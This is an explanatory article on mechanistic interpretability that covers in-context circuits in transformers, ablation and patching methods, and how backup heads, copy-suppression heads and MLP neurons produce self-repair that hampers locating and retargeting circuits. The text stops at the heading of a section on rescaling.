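# Self-repair and redundant attention heads as obstacles to locating and editing in-context circuits

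## In-context circuits and the experiments used to find and change them

In-context learning is a language model's ability to carry out a task that appears only in its prompt. For example, if a user types two English words, each with its French translation, and then a third English word, the model supplies the French for the third without any change to its weights (the numbers that training fixed). Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, point out that the term is also used more loosely for the general tendency of a model's predictions to improve as a text goes on. Work on in-context circuits mostly concerns the narrower sense, in which a few examples or facts in the prompt determine the correct answer.

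Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the computations inside trained networks, explains a model's behaviour in terms of circuits. A circuit is a subset of a network's components that together produce some behaviour, and an in-context circuit is one that uses information in the prompt to produce the answer. In transformers, the architecture behind most current language models, attention heads are the components that move information from one part of a prompt to another, so the known in-context circuits consist largely of heads. Researchers find these circuits by interfering with heads while the model runs and checking how the answer changes.

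That method works less well when several heads do the same job or when heads respond to changes elsewhere in the network, as is often the case. When an experimenter removes some heads that share a job, later parts of the network change their output in a way that partly preserves the answer. Researchers call this response self-repair. It makes circuits hard to find in full and may also make them hard to change.

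### From prompt to logits

A transformer splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns each one a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. A typical layer contains several attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a block of neurons that processes each token position separately. Each head and MLP adds its output to the vector at a position instead of overwriting it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running total the residual stream. At any depth, it equals the original token vector plus everything that earlier heads and MLPs have added. The stream does no processing itself but serves as a shared channel, so a head in layer 2 can affect a head in layer 9 without a dedicated connection between them.

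By convention a head "reads" from the stream and "writes" to it. On the reading side, the head multiplies the vector at the current position by one weight matrix to get a query, and the vectors at this and all earlier positions by another matrix to get keys. The dot product of the query with each key gives a score, and a softmax function converts the scores into attention weights that add up to one. On the writing side, a third matrix, W_V, turns the vector at each position into a value. The head averages the values according to the attention weights, and a fourth matrix, W_O, maps that average back into the stream. If x_j is the vector at position j, and A_ij is the weight that position i gives to position j, then the head adds to position i

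W_O · (sum over j of A_ij · W_V · x_j).

Elhage and colleagues treat each attention head as two separable circuits. The queries and keys determine where the head gets information, and the values and output matrix determine what it does with that information. Changing where a head attends therefore involves editing different weights than changing what it writes.

After the last layer the model rescales the final vector to a standard size (the operation is LayerNorm or RMSNorm, depending on the model) and multiplies it by an unembedding matrix. The result is one raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and a higher logit means a more probable next token. Because the final vector is a sum and matrix multiplication preserves sums, each logit is a sum too, provided that one holds the rescaling factor fixed. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*,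 write the logit of the correct token as

logit = w · C_1 + w · C_2 + … + constant,

where C_1, C_2 and so on are the outputs of the individual components at the final position and w is the direction in the stream that raises that token's logit. So one can ask how much of the score for a word came straight from a particular head, and get a number.

### Three mechanisms

Given the text "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", a language model will tend to continue with "sat". Two heads in different layers are enough to do this. In the earlier layer, a previous-token head copies into each position some information about the token just before it, so the position of "sat" now contains the information that "cat" preceded it. In the later layer, an induction head at the second "cat" forms a query that matches keys containing that information. It therefore attends to "sat", copies it, and raises its logit.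 Elhage and colleagues found this circuit in models with two layers of attention and no MLPs. A single layer cannot implement it, because the second step needs the output of the first.

The procedure does not depend on what the words mean, so it also works on sequences of random tokens. Olsson and colleagues therefore define an induction head by two behaviors on a repeated random sequence. The head attends to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token (prefix matching), and it raises the logit of the token it attends to (copying).

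*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) uses a prompt like "hot: cold, fast: slow, good:" as an illustration. Some part of the model has to register that the task is opposites, because the answer, "bad", is not in the prompt to be copied. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) located heads whose output carries this information. They first averaged each head's output over many prompts that demonstrate one task. Then they ran the model on prompts whose example answers they had shuffled, so that the examples no longer showed any rule, and replaced one head's output with its average from the unshuffled prompts. The head's score was the resulting rise in the probability of the correct answer. In GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters and 448 heads, they took the ten heads with the highest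 scores across all tasks and added up their average outputs for a given task. The sum is called the function vector for that task, and the ten heads are called function-vector heads.

A function vector can stand in for the examples in a prompt. Todd and colleagues added one to the residual stream at the last token of prompts that held only the query word. Average accuracy on six tasks rose from 5.5% to 57.5% in GPT-J and from 8.2% to 83.8% in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, counting only queries that the model answers correctly when given ten examples. Adding the vector in late layers had much less effect, which suggests that it triggers later computation rather than writing the answer directly. However, the 2025 paper *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* reports no success so far in getting function vectors to trigger tasks without examples in Google's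 Gemma 3 models.

Function-vector heads and induction heads are mostly different heads. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, scored every head in 12 models on both measures and compared the top 2% on each. The two sets had no heads in common in seven models and overlapped by 5 to 15% in the other five. But the typical function-vector head was at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and the typical induction head ranked similarly high on the function-vector measure. Removing many heads of one kind is therefore likely to remove some of the other function too.

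The third mechanism identifies indirect objects, and researchers first noticed much of what follows while studying it. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", a model should answer "Mary", the indirect object. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced how GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 heads, does this. In effect, the model lists the names, removes the one that occurs twice, and outputs the one that remains. Duplicate-token heads, active at the second "John", detect that the name is a repeat. S-inhibition heads (S for the subject, John) move this information to the end of the prompt, where it changes the queries of the name-mover heads so that they attend less to "John". The name-mover heads then attend to "Mary" and copy it. Wang and colleagues tested the copying separately by computing what each name mover would output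 if it attended only to a given name. For all three name movers, that name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

The full circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. One class consists of backup heads, which copy the name only after the regular name movers are removed.

The usual score on this task is the logit difference, which is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Anything that raises both logits equally leaves the score unchanged. GPT-2 small has an average logit difference of 3.56 and gives the correct name the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

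### Ablation and patching

Ablating a component means replacing its output during a run with something that lacks the information of interest. Zero ablation replaces the output with zeros. This is simple but crude, because later components may rely on the component's average output as a constant background, which zeros remove. Wang and colleagues found the results noisy and instead used mean ablation, which substitutes the component's average output over a set of prompts. What this removes depends on the prompts chosen. They averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, because an average over the original sentences would have preserved the information that a name occurs twice, and detecting that repetition is half the task. Resample ablation substitutes the component's output on another, unrelated input. This keeps the network closer than zero ablation does to states it reaches in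 normal use, but results vary more from one replacement to the next.

The three methods remove different amounts of signal. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, place them on a single scale. At +1 the component keeps its ordinary output, at −1 it has the output from a partner prompt with the opposite answer, and 0 is the midpoint. The position of a zero or mean ablation on that scale depends on the prompt, and the experimenter usually doesn't know it.

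Activation patching is the more general operation. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates it with two prompts, "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The experimenter runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its internal activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt and overwrites one component's output with the saved Louvre output. If the logit of "Paris" rises and that of "Rome" falls, the component carries information about which landmark the prompt names. The experimenter repeats this for every component. Because the prompts share their language and grammar, the test misses components that deal only with those, and a different pair of prompts would reveal different components.

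The direction of patching also matters. One can patch a corrupted activation into a good run to see what breaks, or a good activation into a corrupted run to see what it restores. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine two components, A and B, that feed a third. If the third needs both, corrupting either one breaks the behaviour, and restoring just one achieves nothing. If either one is enough, corrupting A alone does nothing because B still works, while restoring either brings the behaviour back. Redundant heads are of this second kind, so ablation, which only breaks things, is the wrong way to find them.

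Patching can also steer a model. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) uses sequences that follow the pattern ABA or ABB. Given a prompt with a single A and B and no examples to show which pattern applied, the model followed the ABA rule 1% of the time and the ABB rule 8%. The experimenters then ran the same prompt while patching in the outputs of 16 of 208 heads from a run with ten examples. The model answered A 56% of the time when those examples followed ABA, and B 73% of the time when they followed ABB. Patching random heads outside the circuit left ABA accuracy below 1%.

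### Direct effect, total effect and self-repair

Two natural measures of how much a head matters for an answer are its direct effect and its total effect. The direct effect is what the head adds to the answer's score, the term w · C in the sum above, ignoring any influence on later components. The total effect is how far the score moves when one ablates the head and lets everything after it respond. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, define both as interventions that set a component to a replacement value. The change runs through the whole network when measuring the total effect, while measuring the direct effect requires freezing every other component at its output from the undamaged run. With zero ablation and a fixed rescaling factor, the direct-effect intervention gives w · C, apart from the sign.

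A head can matter a great deal without directly affecting the output. The duplicate-token heads, for example, write at the second "John" and not at the last position, so they can contribute only through other heads. McGrath and colleagues measured the direct and total effects of ablating each layer of a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family on factual-recall prompts. In most layers and on most prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect because later layers made up part of the loss. Without this compensation, one would expect the total effect to be at least as large as the direct one, because ablating a component also removes input that later components depend on.

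Rushing and Nanda measure the amount made up as

self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect.

Suppose a head has a direct effect of 0.5 on the correct token. Resample ablation replaces its output with its output from unrelated text, which has almost no direct effect on that token, so the direct effect changes by about −0.5. If nothing downstream changed, the logit would fall by 0.5. Suppose it falls by only 0.2. Then self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, so later components have made up three fifths of the loss. A result above 0.5 would mean the token's logit is higher without the head. A result below zero, for a head that was helping, would mean later components work worse without it, which Rushing and Nanda call breakage. The formula combines all later changes, whether in heads, in MLPs or in the final rescaling, so it does not identify which of them produced the result.

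Self-repair differs from parallel redundancy, in which several components do the same job in a normal run and the rest suffice when one is lost. Suppose two heads, P and Q, with Q in a later layer, are the only components that affect the logit difference between "Mary" and "John". If each adds 2, the difference is 4, and ablating P lowers it to 2. The model still favors "Mary", but the difference has fallen by exactly P's contribution and Q's contribution has not changed, so self-repair is zero. Now suppose P adds 4 and Q adds nothing unless P is ablated, in which case Q adds 3. Ablating P again leaves "Mary" ahead, but the difference falls by only 1, from 4 to 3, while P's direct effect falls by 4, so self-repair is 3.

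An experimenter who records only whether the model says "Mary" cannot tell these cases apart. To distinguish them, the experimenter can ablate P while holding Q's output fixed at its value from the undamaged run. The difference then stays at 2 in the redundant pair and drops to 0 in the self-repairing pair. Real circuits can contain both arrangements.

### Retargeting

Finding a circuit is often a step towards changing it. Retargeting a mechanism means changing what it looks for or produces while leaving the rest of it in place. For example, one might alter the name movers' queries so that they pick out the repeated name. GPT-2 small would then output "John" using the same heads that used to produce "Mary". Retargeting is attractive because it reuses a skill the network has already learned.

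One source of the idea is a much more ambitious proposal, John Wentworth's 2022 essay *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment: Just Retarget the Search*. Wentworth assumes that an advanced AI contains a general-purpose search process, a part that takes a goal and works out how to reach it, and that the AI also has an internal concept of whatever people want it to aim at, such as the user's intention. With good enough interpretability tools, researchers could find both and rewire the search to aim at the concept. That would remove the danger that training leaves the system with some other goal of its own. Researchers would still have to choose the goal, and Wentworth did not consider the plan robust enough to try on a superintelligence.

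Commenters on the essay doubted the first assumption. One gave the example of the chess program Stockfish, whose search is fast because it uses shortcuts that help it win. The commenter argued that these shortcuts, including the whole table of solved endgames, would be useless if the goal were to keep as many pawns as possible. Wentworth replied to this line of objection that many shortcuts depend on the environment and not on the goal.

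An induction head or a name mover head is much simpler than a general search process. But retargeting any of them requires locating the mechanism and then redirecting it, and people can already try both steps in small models.

Locating a mechanism requires finding all of its parts. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, observe that a circuit can fully account for the intact model and still be incomplete under the ablation used to test it, because heads that did nothing before now produce the answer. A patch lasts for one run, so redirecting the mechanism permanently means changing weights, which affects every later input. Editing even a single head is not straightforward. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), which edits the weights of attention heads directly, found it hard to install a new behaviour by changing only what a head writes, and succeeded when the edit also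 covered the query and key. Even after one head is successfully redirected, other heads may still perform its original function, or may start to once the first head stops.

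## Heads that take over when the primary heads are removed

The best-studied backup heads copy "Mary" in GPT-2 small. Wang and colleagues came across them during a routine check for missed name movers, which they ran because each class of head in their circuit had several members. If their list was complete, removing all the name movers should have ruined the model's performance, because nothing else was supposed to copy the name to the output.

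Wang and colleagues identified three name mover heads: 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0. (The first number is the layer and the second is the head, both counted from zero.) They used path patching, a form of activation patching that changes a head's output along only one route, in this case the direct route from the head to the logits. For each head, they replaced the output along that route with the head's output on a sentence with three unrelated names, while holding every other attention head at its normal output. This lowered the logit difference most for the three name movers.

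Wang and colleagues then mean-ablated all three heads at once, and the logit difference fell by only 5%. When they repeated the path patching in the ablated model, heads that had previously added a little to the difference had become the main contributors. They selected eight of these, excluding heads that already belonged to another class and heads with an effect below 2%. They describe the choice of eight as arbitrary.

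Before the knockout, the eight heads behaved in four different ways. Four of them (9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10) already behaved much like name movers, attending to "Mary" and copying it. Heads 10.2 and 11.9 attended equally to "Mary" and the first "John" and copied both. Head 11.2 attended more to the first "John" and mostly copied it. Head 9.7 attended to the second "John", and its output lowered the logit difference.

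"Backup" is a misleading name for two of the eight heads, 9.0 and 9.7. All the heads in a layer read the residual stream before any of them writes to it, so removing the name movers 9.6 and 9.9, which are in the same layer, or 10.0, which is in a later one, cannot change the input or output of 9.0 and 9.7. The removal can change what those outputs add to the score only through the rescaling at the end of the model. Wang and colleagues chose backup heads by their effect after the knockout, not by how much that effect had grown, so their selection could include heads whose output never changed.

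The model's ordinary behaviour does not show that the backup heads are needed. Wang and colleagues also tested a smaller circuit with no backup heads or suppressors, and its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's. The full model scored much higher than the small circuit only when they knocked out whole classes of heads from both. This was because the full model still had other heads that could copy the name.

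### What the backups add

In 2026, Gong and colleagues measured the same heads in more detail, using one sentence template, four random samples of 96 prompts, and zero ablation. They also calculated how much each group of heads contributed directly to the logit difference, with and without the three name movers.

| | Intact model | Name movers removed |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | +2.52 | 0 |
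| Eight backup heads | +0.57 | +1.68 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | +0.39 |
| Logit difference | 2.57 | 2.29 |

The first three rows do not add up exactly to the last because MLPs and other parts of the model also contribute.

Removing the name movers took away 2.52, but the logit difference fell by only 0.28. By the formula for self-repair, later changes made up the other 2.24, or almost nine tenths of the loss. The backups supplied about half of this, 1.11. Most of the rest came from the other 133 heads, including two suppressors, 10.7 and 11.10, which normally lower the score for "Mary" but do so less once the name movers are gone. So the eight backups only partly explain the model's resilience, even on the task where researchers discovered them.

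The backups also combine the two pure cases from the earlier example of heads P and Q. They add 0.57 when the model is intact, which is parallel redundancy, and another 1.11 after the primary heads are removed, which is mostly self-repair. Some of the 1.11 comes from the final rescaling, since Gong and colleagues calculated each column with the rescaling factor from its own run. In a separate test, they held the rescaling factors throughout the model at their normal values and measured how much more each head mattered after the removal. The backups kept about 80% of their increase, so rescaling accounts for a minor part of it.

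A drop of 0.28 from 2.57 is 11%, about twice the 5% that Wang and colleagues reported. Neither paper isolates the reason, but the experiments differ in several ways. Wang and colleagues used 15 templates, on which the intact model has a larger logit difference of 3.56, so their 5% is a drop of about 0.18. They also used mean ablation, which, unlike zero ablation, preserves the constant part of a head's output. The choice of prompts probably matters too. The drop was 0.23 in another series of runs by Gong and colleagues, which also ended with the three heads completely removed.

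### Removing both groups

If backups compensate for missing name movers, then removing both should do more damage than the separate removals combined. Gong and colleagues ablated the eleven heads one at a time, and the drops in the logit difference added up to 0.67, with 0.30 from the name movers and 0.37 from the backups. When they ablated all eleven together, the drop was 1.30, or 1.9 times as large. For a random set of eleven heads, the joint drop was about equal to the sum of the individual drops.

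Removing only the three name movers lowered performance by 0.28, slightly less than the sum of the drops from removing each one separately. Removing only the eight backups lowered it by 0.30. Someone testing only one group at a time could conclude that the model hardly depends on either.

With all eleven heads removed, about half of the logit difference remained and the model still got 71% of the prompts right, so other heads must be helping. Gong and colleagues found two likely candidates, 11.1 and 11.6, by looking only at the intact model. They did this because Wang and colleagues had identified the backups by what they did after a knockout, which makes it unsurprising that those heads respond to one. Gong and colleagues searched for heads that attend to "Mary" from the end of the prompt and have weights suited to copying names, then separated the strong contributors from the weak ones.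 The three strongest were exactly the known name movers. Of the five weak ones, three were on the original list of backups and the other two were 11.1 and 11.6.

After the name movers were removed, the direct contribution of these five heads rose by 0.19, compared with 0.05 for control heads in the same layers. This suggests that one can recognise at least some backup heads in advance by looking for heads that can copy the right name but do little copying.

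### Why freezing is a better test

The backups write more in favour of "Mary" after the damage, with their direct contribution rising from 0.57 to 1.68, but how much this helps the final answer is unclear because direct contributions leave out how later components respond. For example, a suppressor in layer 11 could cancel most of what a backup in layer 10 writes for "Mary" without changing the backup's entry in the table.

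Gong and colleagues therefore removed the three name movers and froze only the backups, leaving everything else free to respond. The cost of freezing is

logit difference with name movers removed − logit difference with name movers removed and backups frozen.

It came to 0.57, which would bring the difference from 2.29 down to about 1.72. (This equals the backups' normal direct contribution by coincidence.) The backups' response therefore helps the model choose "Mary".

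Freezing the backups also separates this response from their usual contribution, which freezing preserves and ablation removes. With the name movers already ablated, ablating the backups lowered the logit difference by a further 1.02, while freezing them lowered it by 0.57. Roughly half of the backups' contribution in the damaged model therefore comes from changes in their output, and the rest was present before the name movers were ablated.

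The loss from freezing the backup heads is only about half of the 1.11 rise in direct contribution. One likely reason is that later components partly compensate when the backups cannot respond. Six of the eight backups are in layers 9 and 10, so at least one layer of heads comes after them. For the same reason, the losses from freezing several groups in turn need not add up to the total self-repair.

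The test also can't establish that a set of heads are backups, because a large drop in performance shows only that they matter after the damage. Gong and colleagues also ranked all heads by how much their direct contribution rose, which is close to how Wang and colleagues found the backups, and froze the top eight. This reduced performance by 1.62, far more than freezing the known backups did. But the top eight repeatedly included head 10.7, a suppressor. A frozen suppressor keeps lowering the score for "Mary" at full strength, which hurts performance without showing that the head ever copied the name. The choice of comparison set also matters, since freezing eight random heads reduced performance by 0.27 on average, with a spread of 0.37 across the four samples.

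### Head 10.6

Head 10.6 is an example of this change. In the intact model, it gives 29% of its attention at the end of the prompt to "Mary", compared with averages of 59% for the regular name movers, 19% for the eight backups and 3% for other heads. Yet the head adds only 0.07 to the logit difference. After Gong and colleagues removed the name movers, it added 0.21, while a randomly chosen comparison head stayed near 0.01.

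So head 10.6 was already attending to the right word, and its contribution tripled after the name movers were removed. Its increase of 0.14 is only about an eighth of the total for the group, and no single backup head replaces the name movers. Removing 10.6 as well would change little, because several other heads make contributions of similar size.

The backups' response also grows with the amount of damage. Gong and colleagues removed the name movers one by one and measured how much the logit difference fell when they then ablated a backup. The average drop per backup was 0.046 with all the name movers in place, 0.059 with one gone, 0.083 with two gone and 0.102 with all three gone. Random heads showed no such trend. When they weakened all three name movers together in steps of a quarter, the backups' importance again rose steadily. Ahmad and colleagues varied the strength of the intervention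 on the same task and found that seven of the ten heads it could reach responded in proportion to its strength.

### What the name movers' output does to a backup

A backup head reads only from the residual stream, so removing a name mover can affect it only by changing what the stream contains.

Rushing and Nanda gave the backup heads the residual stream as it was before the name movers wrote to it, and the backup heads began to move names. The information needed to find and copy "Mary" is therefore already in the stream at that point, and something added afterwards normally suppresses the backup heads. The experiment does not identify what suppresses them, because it also removes everything else that the model writes between the two sets of heads.

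McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, traced the influence to the name movers by examining the weights. When a name mover copies "Mary", it adds its output to the residual stream from which later heads form their queries, which changes how well those queries match the keys for different names. They calculated this effect for the 141 names that are single tokens in GPT-2 small's vocabulary. For each name, they calculated what a name mover would write after attending to it, used this as the query of a later head, and ranked all the names by how well their keys matched. The name mover's output draws the later head towards the copied name if that name ranks near the top, and steers the head away from it if it ranks near the bottom.

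Backup heads turned out to be of the second kind. When a name mover copies "Mary", a backup attends less to "Mary" and so copies it less. Without the name mover, the backup attends more to "Mary" and its contribution rises. This would mean that head 10.6's 29% attention to "Mary" is what remains after the name movers have reduced it. Suppressors, by contrast, attend more to a name that the name movers have copied.

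This also fits the gradual response. If each name mover lowers a backup's attention to "Mary", removing one should restore some of that attention, and removing all three should restore more.

Backup heads may be held back by the part of the name movers' output that raises the logit of "Mary", which lies along that name's unembedding direction. A backup would then hold back according to how strongly the model already favours "Mary". McDougall and colleagues tested this by separating that part of the output from the part at right angles to it, then changing which parts reached the queries of later heads while keeping the rescaling fixed.

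The guess about the unembedding direction was mostly wrong. Removing that direction from the name movers' output made little difference to most of the backups, so the rest of the output is enough to inhibit them. McDougall and colleagues also added scaled copies of head 9.9's output to the stream that later heads use for their queries. If the guess were right, increasing only the part along the unembedding direction should have steadily lowered the backups' attention to "Mary". It did not, although the same procedure raised the suppressors' attention as expected.

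The signal that controls the backup heads is largely orthogonal to the direction that determines the name's score, and McDougall and colleagues could not say what it represents. Researchers therefore cannot yet suppress the backup heads by writing a known signal into the residual stream. An edit that preserves a name mover's effect on the logits but changes the rest of its output could also activate them by accident.

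### The Hydra effect in whole layers

McGrath and colleagues found a similar pattern when studying factual recall in the Chinchilla model, where one prompt asked which sport Honus Wagner played professionally (baseball). They resample-ablated one whole attention layer at a time at the last token. Averaged over 15 alternative prompts, the ablated layer's direct effect on the answer fell to about zero.

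McGrath and colleagues then measured the direct effect of every later layer. In the example they describe most fully, removing attention layer 18 greatly increased the contribution of attention layer 20, while the contributions of the other attention layers barely changed. They called this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grows new heads when someone cuts one off. They admit the name is not quite accurate, since sometimes only one head becomes more important and the compensation is incomplete.

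They regarded these first examples as largely anecdotal, so they ablated each layer on all 1,209 prompts in their dataset. For each ablation, they summed the changes in the direct effects of all later layers and compared the total with the direct effect they had removed. For every ablated layer past the 13th, the later changes restored less than the full loss. Compensation was strongest for the middle layers, where the later changes restored about 70% of the loss.

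Attention layers accounted for only part of that 70%. The rest came from late MLPs that normally suppress the model's top answer, but suppress it less when that answer has less support. Changes in attention played a much larger role after ablations early in the network, but by layer 22 of 32 the MLPs' response was the better predictor of compensation, and at layer 23 almost all of the compensation came from MLPs.

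McGrath and colleagues worked with whole layers and did not identify which heads accounted for layer 20's larger contribution, so the parallel with the backup name movers is only approximate. They measured contributions to the answer's logit, but layer 18 may also supply information that later layers use for other purposes. It is unclear whether layer 20 replaces that information too, or only layer 18's contribution to the logit.

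### Backups in larger models

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, tested larger models on the name task. In GPT-2 XL, they zeroed the ten heads that contributed most to copying the name and left the suppressors intact. Downstream changes restored 0.97 of the lost logit difference, and 0.51 of this came from heads and MLPs other than the suppressors. When they removed twenty or more heads, these other heads and MLPs contributed at least twice as much as the suppressors.

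They then compared six models from the Pythia family, which were trained on the same data in the same order and range from 410 million to 12 billion parameters. In each model they removed enough name-copying heads to take away about 0.8 of direct contribution, subtracted the part that the suppressors restored by suppressing less, and measured how much of the remaining loss the other attention heads made up. These heads made up about 80% of the loss in the smallest model, and their response was comparable to the loss in the three smallest. From 2.8 billion parameters upwards, it was about a tenth of the loss. The remaining loss was about the same size from 1 billion to 12 billion parameters, so a smaller loss does not explain the weaker response in the larger models.

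These percentages are net totals, so a small one can hide real backup heads whose increased contributions are cancelled out by decreases in other heads. Gupta and colleagues checked for this by freezing selected heads after the damage, and found that the response of these heads protected the answer in models of every size. The larger Pythia models therefore still have backup heads, but their attention heads as a whole compensate for much less of the loss.

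The Pythia percentages are not directly comparable with the 70% that McGrath and colleagues found in a model of 7 billion parameters. The 70% figure includes the response of MLPs, which the Pythia percentages leave out, and it comes from factual questions and from ablating whole layers. The two experiments therefore differ in more than model size, and the Pythia results alone do not show that large models in general have weak backups.

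## Suppressors that relax and normalisation that rescales

When GPT-2 small loses its name movers, the backup heads supply about half of what the model regains. Much of the rest comes without any component taking over the copying. Some heads and neurons normally lower the answer's score, and they lower it less when the answer has less support. The normalisation step before the logits can also scale up what remains in the residual stream after an ablation. Either effect makes the score fall by less than the ablated component contributed.

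### Heads that write against a copied word

Given "All's fair in love and", early components of GPT-2 small predict "love" as the next word because it has already appeared. Head 10.7 attends from "and" back to "love" and lowers the logit for "love", which makes "war" more likely. McDougall and colleagues call it copy suppression when earlier components predict a token that already occurs in the text, and a later head attends to that occurrence and lowers the token's logit.

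The weights of head 10.7 show the pattern: the head tends to attend to tokens that other components already predict, and it lowers their logits. For 85% of tokens in the vocabulary, attending to the token produces an output that puts it among the ten tokens whose logits fall most. The test of attention used each token's unembedding direction as a query, because components that predict a token write along that direction. For 96% of tokens, the best-matching key belonged to the same token.

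To test how much of the head's behaviour copy suppression explains on ordinary web text, they kept only the output that copy suppression requires. This was the output from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, limited to the part that lowers each token's own logit. The stripped head retained 77% of the original's effect on the output probabilities, but 45% when measured by the absolute change in loss (the penalty for giving the true next token a low probability). The head is also useful in the undamaged model, where removing its direct effect changes GPT-2 small from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident.

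On the name task, earlier components predict "Mary". Heads 10.7 and 11.10 attend to "Mary" and suppress it, but not enough to change the model's answer. McDougall and colleagues gave these two heads the name movers' output from sentences with unrelated names in place of the original. The heads then attended almost equally to "Mary" and the first "John", with a remaining difference in attention of 0.08 for head 10.7 and 0.0006 for head 11.10. The name movers' output therefore directs the suppressors' attention to "Mary", and removing the name movers leaves the suppressors with much less to suppress.

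McDougall and colleagues estimated how much of the self-repair comes from this. For each later component c, they measured its direct contribution to the logit difference in the intact model, x_c, and after ablating the name movers, y_c. The component's share of self-repair is then

share of c = (y_c − x_c) / (sum of y_i − x_i over all later components i).

A suppressor that goes from −1.5 to −0.5 counts as much here as a backup head that goes from 0 to 1, because each raises the logit difference by 1. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 have a combined share of 39%, and McDougall and colleagues credit nearly all of it to copy suppression, because the attention experiment suggests that the name movers control both heads. The denominator is a net total, so a drop in any component's contribution makes the other shares look larger.

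The estimate is compatible with what Gong and colleagues measured using a different ablation. In their experiment, the direct contributions of the surviving heads rose by about 2.3 in total, and 39% of that is 0.9. Heads outside the backup group gained 1.16, so the suppressors could have gained 0.9.

Of the two suppressors, head 10.7 seems to respond more to changes in the name movers' outputs. Ahmad and colleagues replaced the outputs of name movers 9.6 and 9.9 with those the same heads produce when the two names in the sentence are swapped. Head 10.7 responded seven times as strongly as any other head they could test, while the average response of head 11.10 was too small to distinguish from zero.

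One possible reason is that the two suppressors also affect each other. Once 10.7 has lowered a token's score, 11.10 has less to suppress. Weakening the name movers should therefore affect 11.10 in two opposite ways, because the name has less support but 10.7 also removes less of it. McDougall and colleagues found evidence of this interaction on ordinary text. Cutting off 10.7's influence on all later components raised the model's loss about twice as much as cutting off its influence on all of them except 11.10. A suppressor can thus have a backup that keeps a token's score down when the first suppressor is removed.

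Predicted tokens don't fully explain the behaviour, even for head 10.7. On the name task, the part of the name movers' output along the unembedding direction of "Mary" draws the head's attention to that name, but the perpendicular part matters slightly more. When McDougall and colleagues recalculated the head's attention on web text using only the unembedding directions of earlier tokens, they preserved just 25% of the head's effect. Including related words and fitting a correction for each token raised the figure to 61%.

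Other models have similar heads. In GPT-2 medium, the same test of attention weights picked out two of the three heads that work most strongly against the correct name. Some Pythia models also have copy suppression, but in a weaker form.

Copy suppression could complicate retargeting as well as ablation. If someone changed the name movers to copy "John" instead of "Mary", head 10.7 should start to suppress "John", because it responds mostly to the prediction rather than the task. The edit would then change the logits less than the name movers' new output would on its own.

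### Neurons that cancel part of an earlier contribution

MLPs can weaken a prediction too, as the late MLPs in the Chinchilla model do. McGrath and colleagues call this erasure.

They use a small example to show why erasure is easy to confuse with replacement. Suppose an early component contributes x to the output and a later one contributes f, so the output is x + f. In erasure, f always equals −x, so the output is zero whether or not the early component works. In replacement, f is zero in the intact model and supplies the missing amount only when the early component fails, so the output stays at its original value. Ablating the early component changes nothing in either case, but its contribution reaches the intact model's output only in replacement.

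Real erasure is usually partial. Rushing and Nanda give the example of a component P that adds x to a logit and a later component N that responds by adding −0.7x. Together they add 0.3x. If an experimenter zero-ablates P, then N has nothing to cancel and its contribution also goes to zero. The logit falls by only 0.3x, although P's direct effect was x. By the formula for self-repair,

−0.3x − (−x) = 0.7x.

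With x = 2, P adds 2 to the logit and N subtracts 1.4. Ablating P also stops N from subtracting, so the logit falls by only 0.6 and the measured self-repair is 1.4. Rushing and Nanda call this effect anti-erasure, which requires N to respond to P. If a third component drove both, N would still subtract 1.4 after the ablation, and the logit would fall by the full 2.

To find out which neurons do this, they ablated single heads, including head 10.11 in Pythia-160M, which comes just before the last MLP layer, and examined that last layer. They selected the tokens on which the layer repaired the most and, for each one, picked out the neuron that contributed most to the repair. Usually that neuron lowered the correct token's score in the intact model and lowered it less after the ablation. The layer as a whole nearly always raised the score, so an experimenter who measured only whole layers would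 miss the neurons that lower it.

A single neuron can account for a noticeable part of the repair. For head 30.8 in Llama-7B, Rushing and Nanda took the 2% of tokens on which the head had its largest direct effects. On over 40% of these, the neuron that repaired the most, out of 11,008 in the layer, made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect. But that neuron can differ from token to token. Rushing and Nanda also took the tokens on which head 10.11 in Pythia-160M was repaired most, and listed the ten neurons that contributed most on each. No neuron appeared on more than 16% of the lists. A few neurons do much of the repair on any one token, but freezing a short, fixed list of them would leave most of the repair in place on other tokens.

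These results do not show that a few neurons explain everything the layer does. In the four models that Rushing and Nanda examined, about 60% of the neurons in the last MLP layer hardly changed after an ablation. The other 40% changed slightly in both directions, and many of their changes cancelled out, so the top few neurons can together repair more than the whole layer does. Picking the largest of thousands of changes also favours neurons that changed for unrelated reasons.

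Not every repairing neuron is an eraser. In three of the models, the neurons that repaired most had typically lowered the right answer's score before the ablation, but in Llama-7B only the top-ranked neuron had. Those ranked below it repaired the loss by increasing their support for the answer, which is closer to what backup heads do.

### How rescaling shrinks a loss

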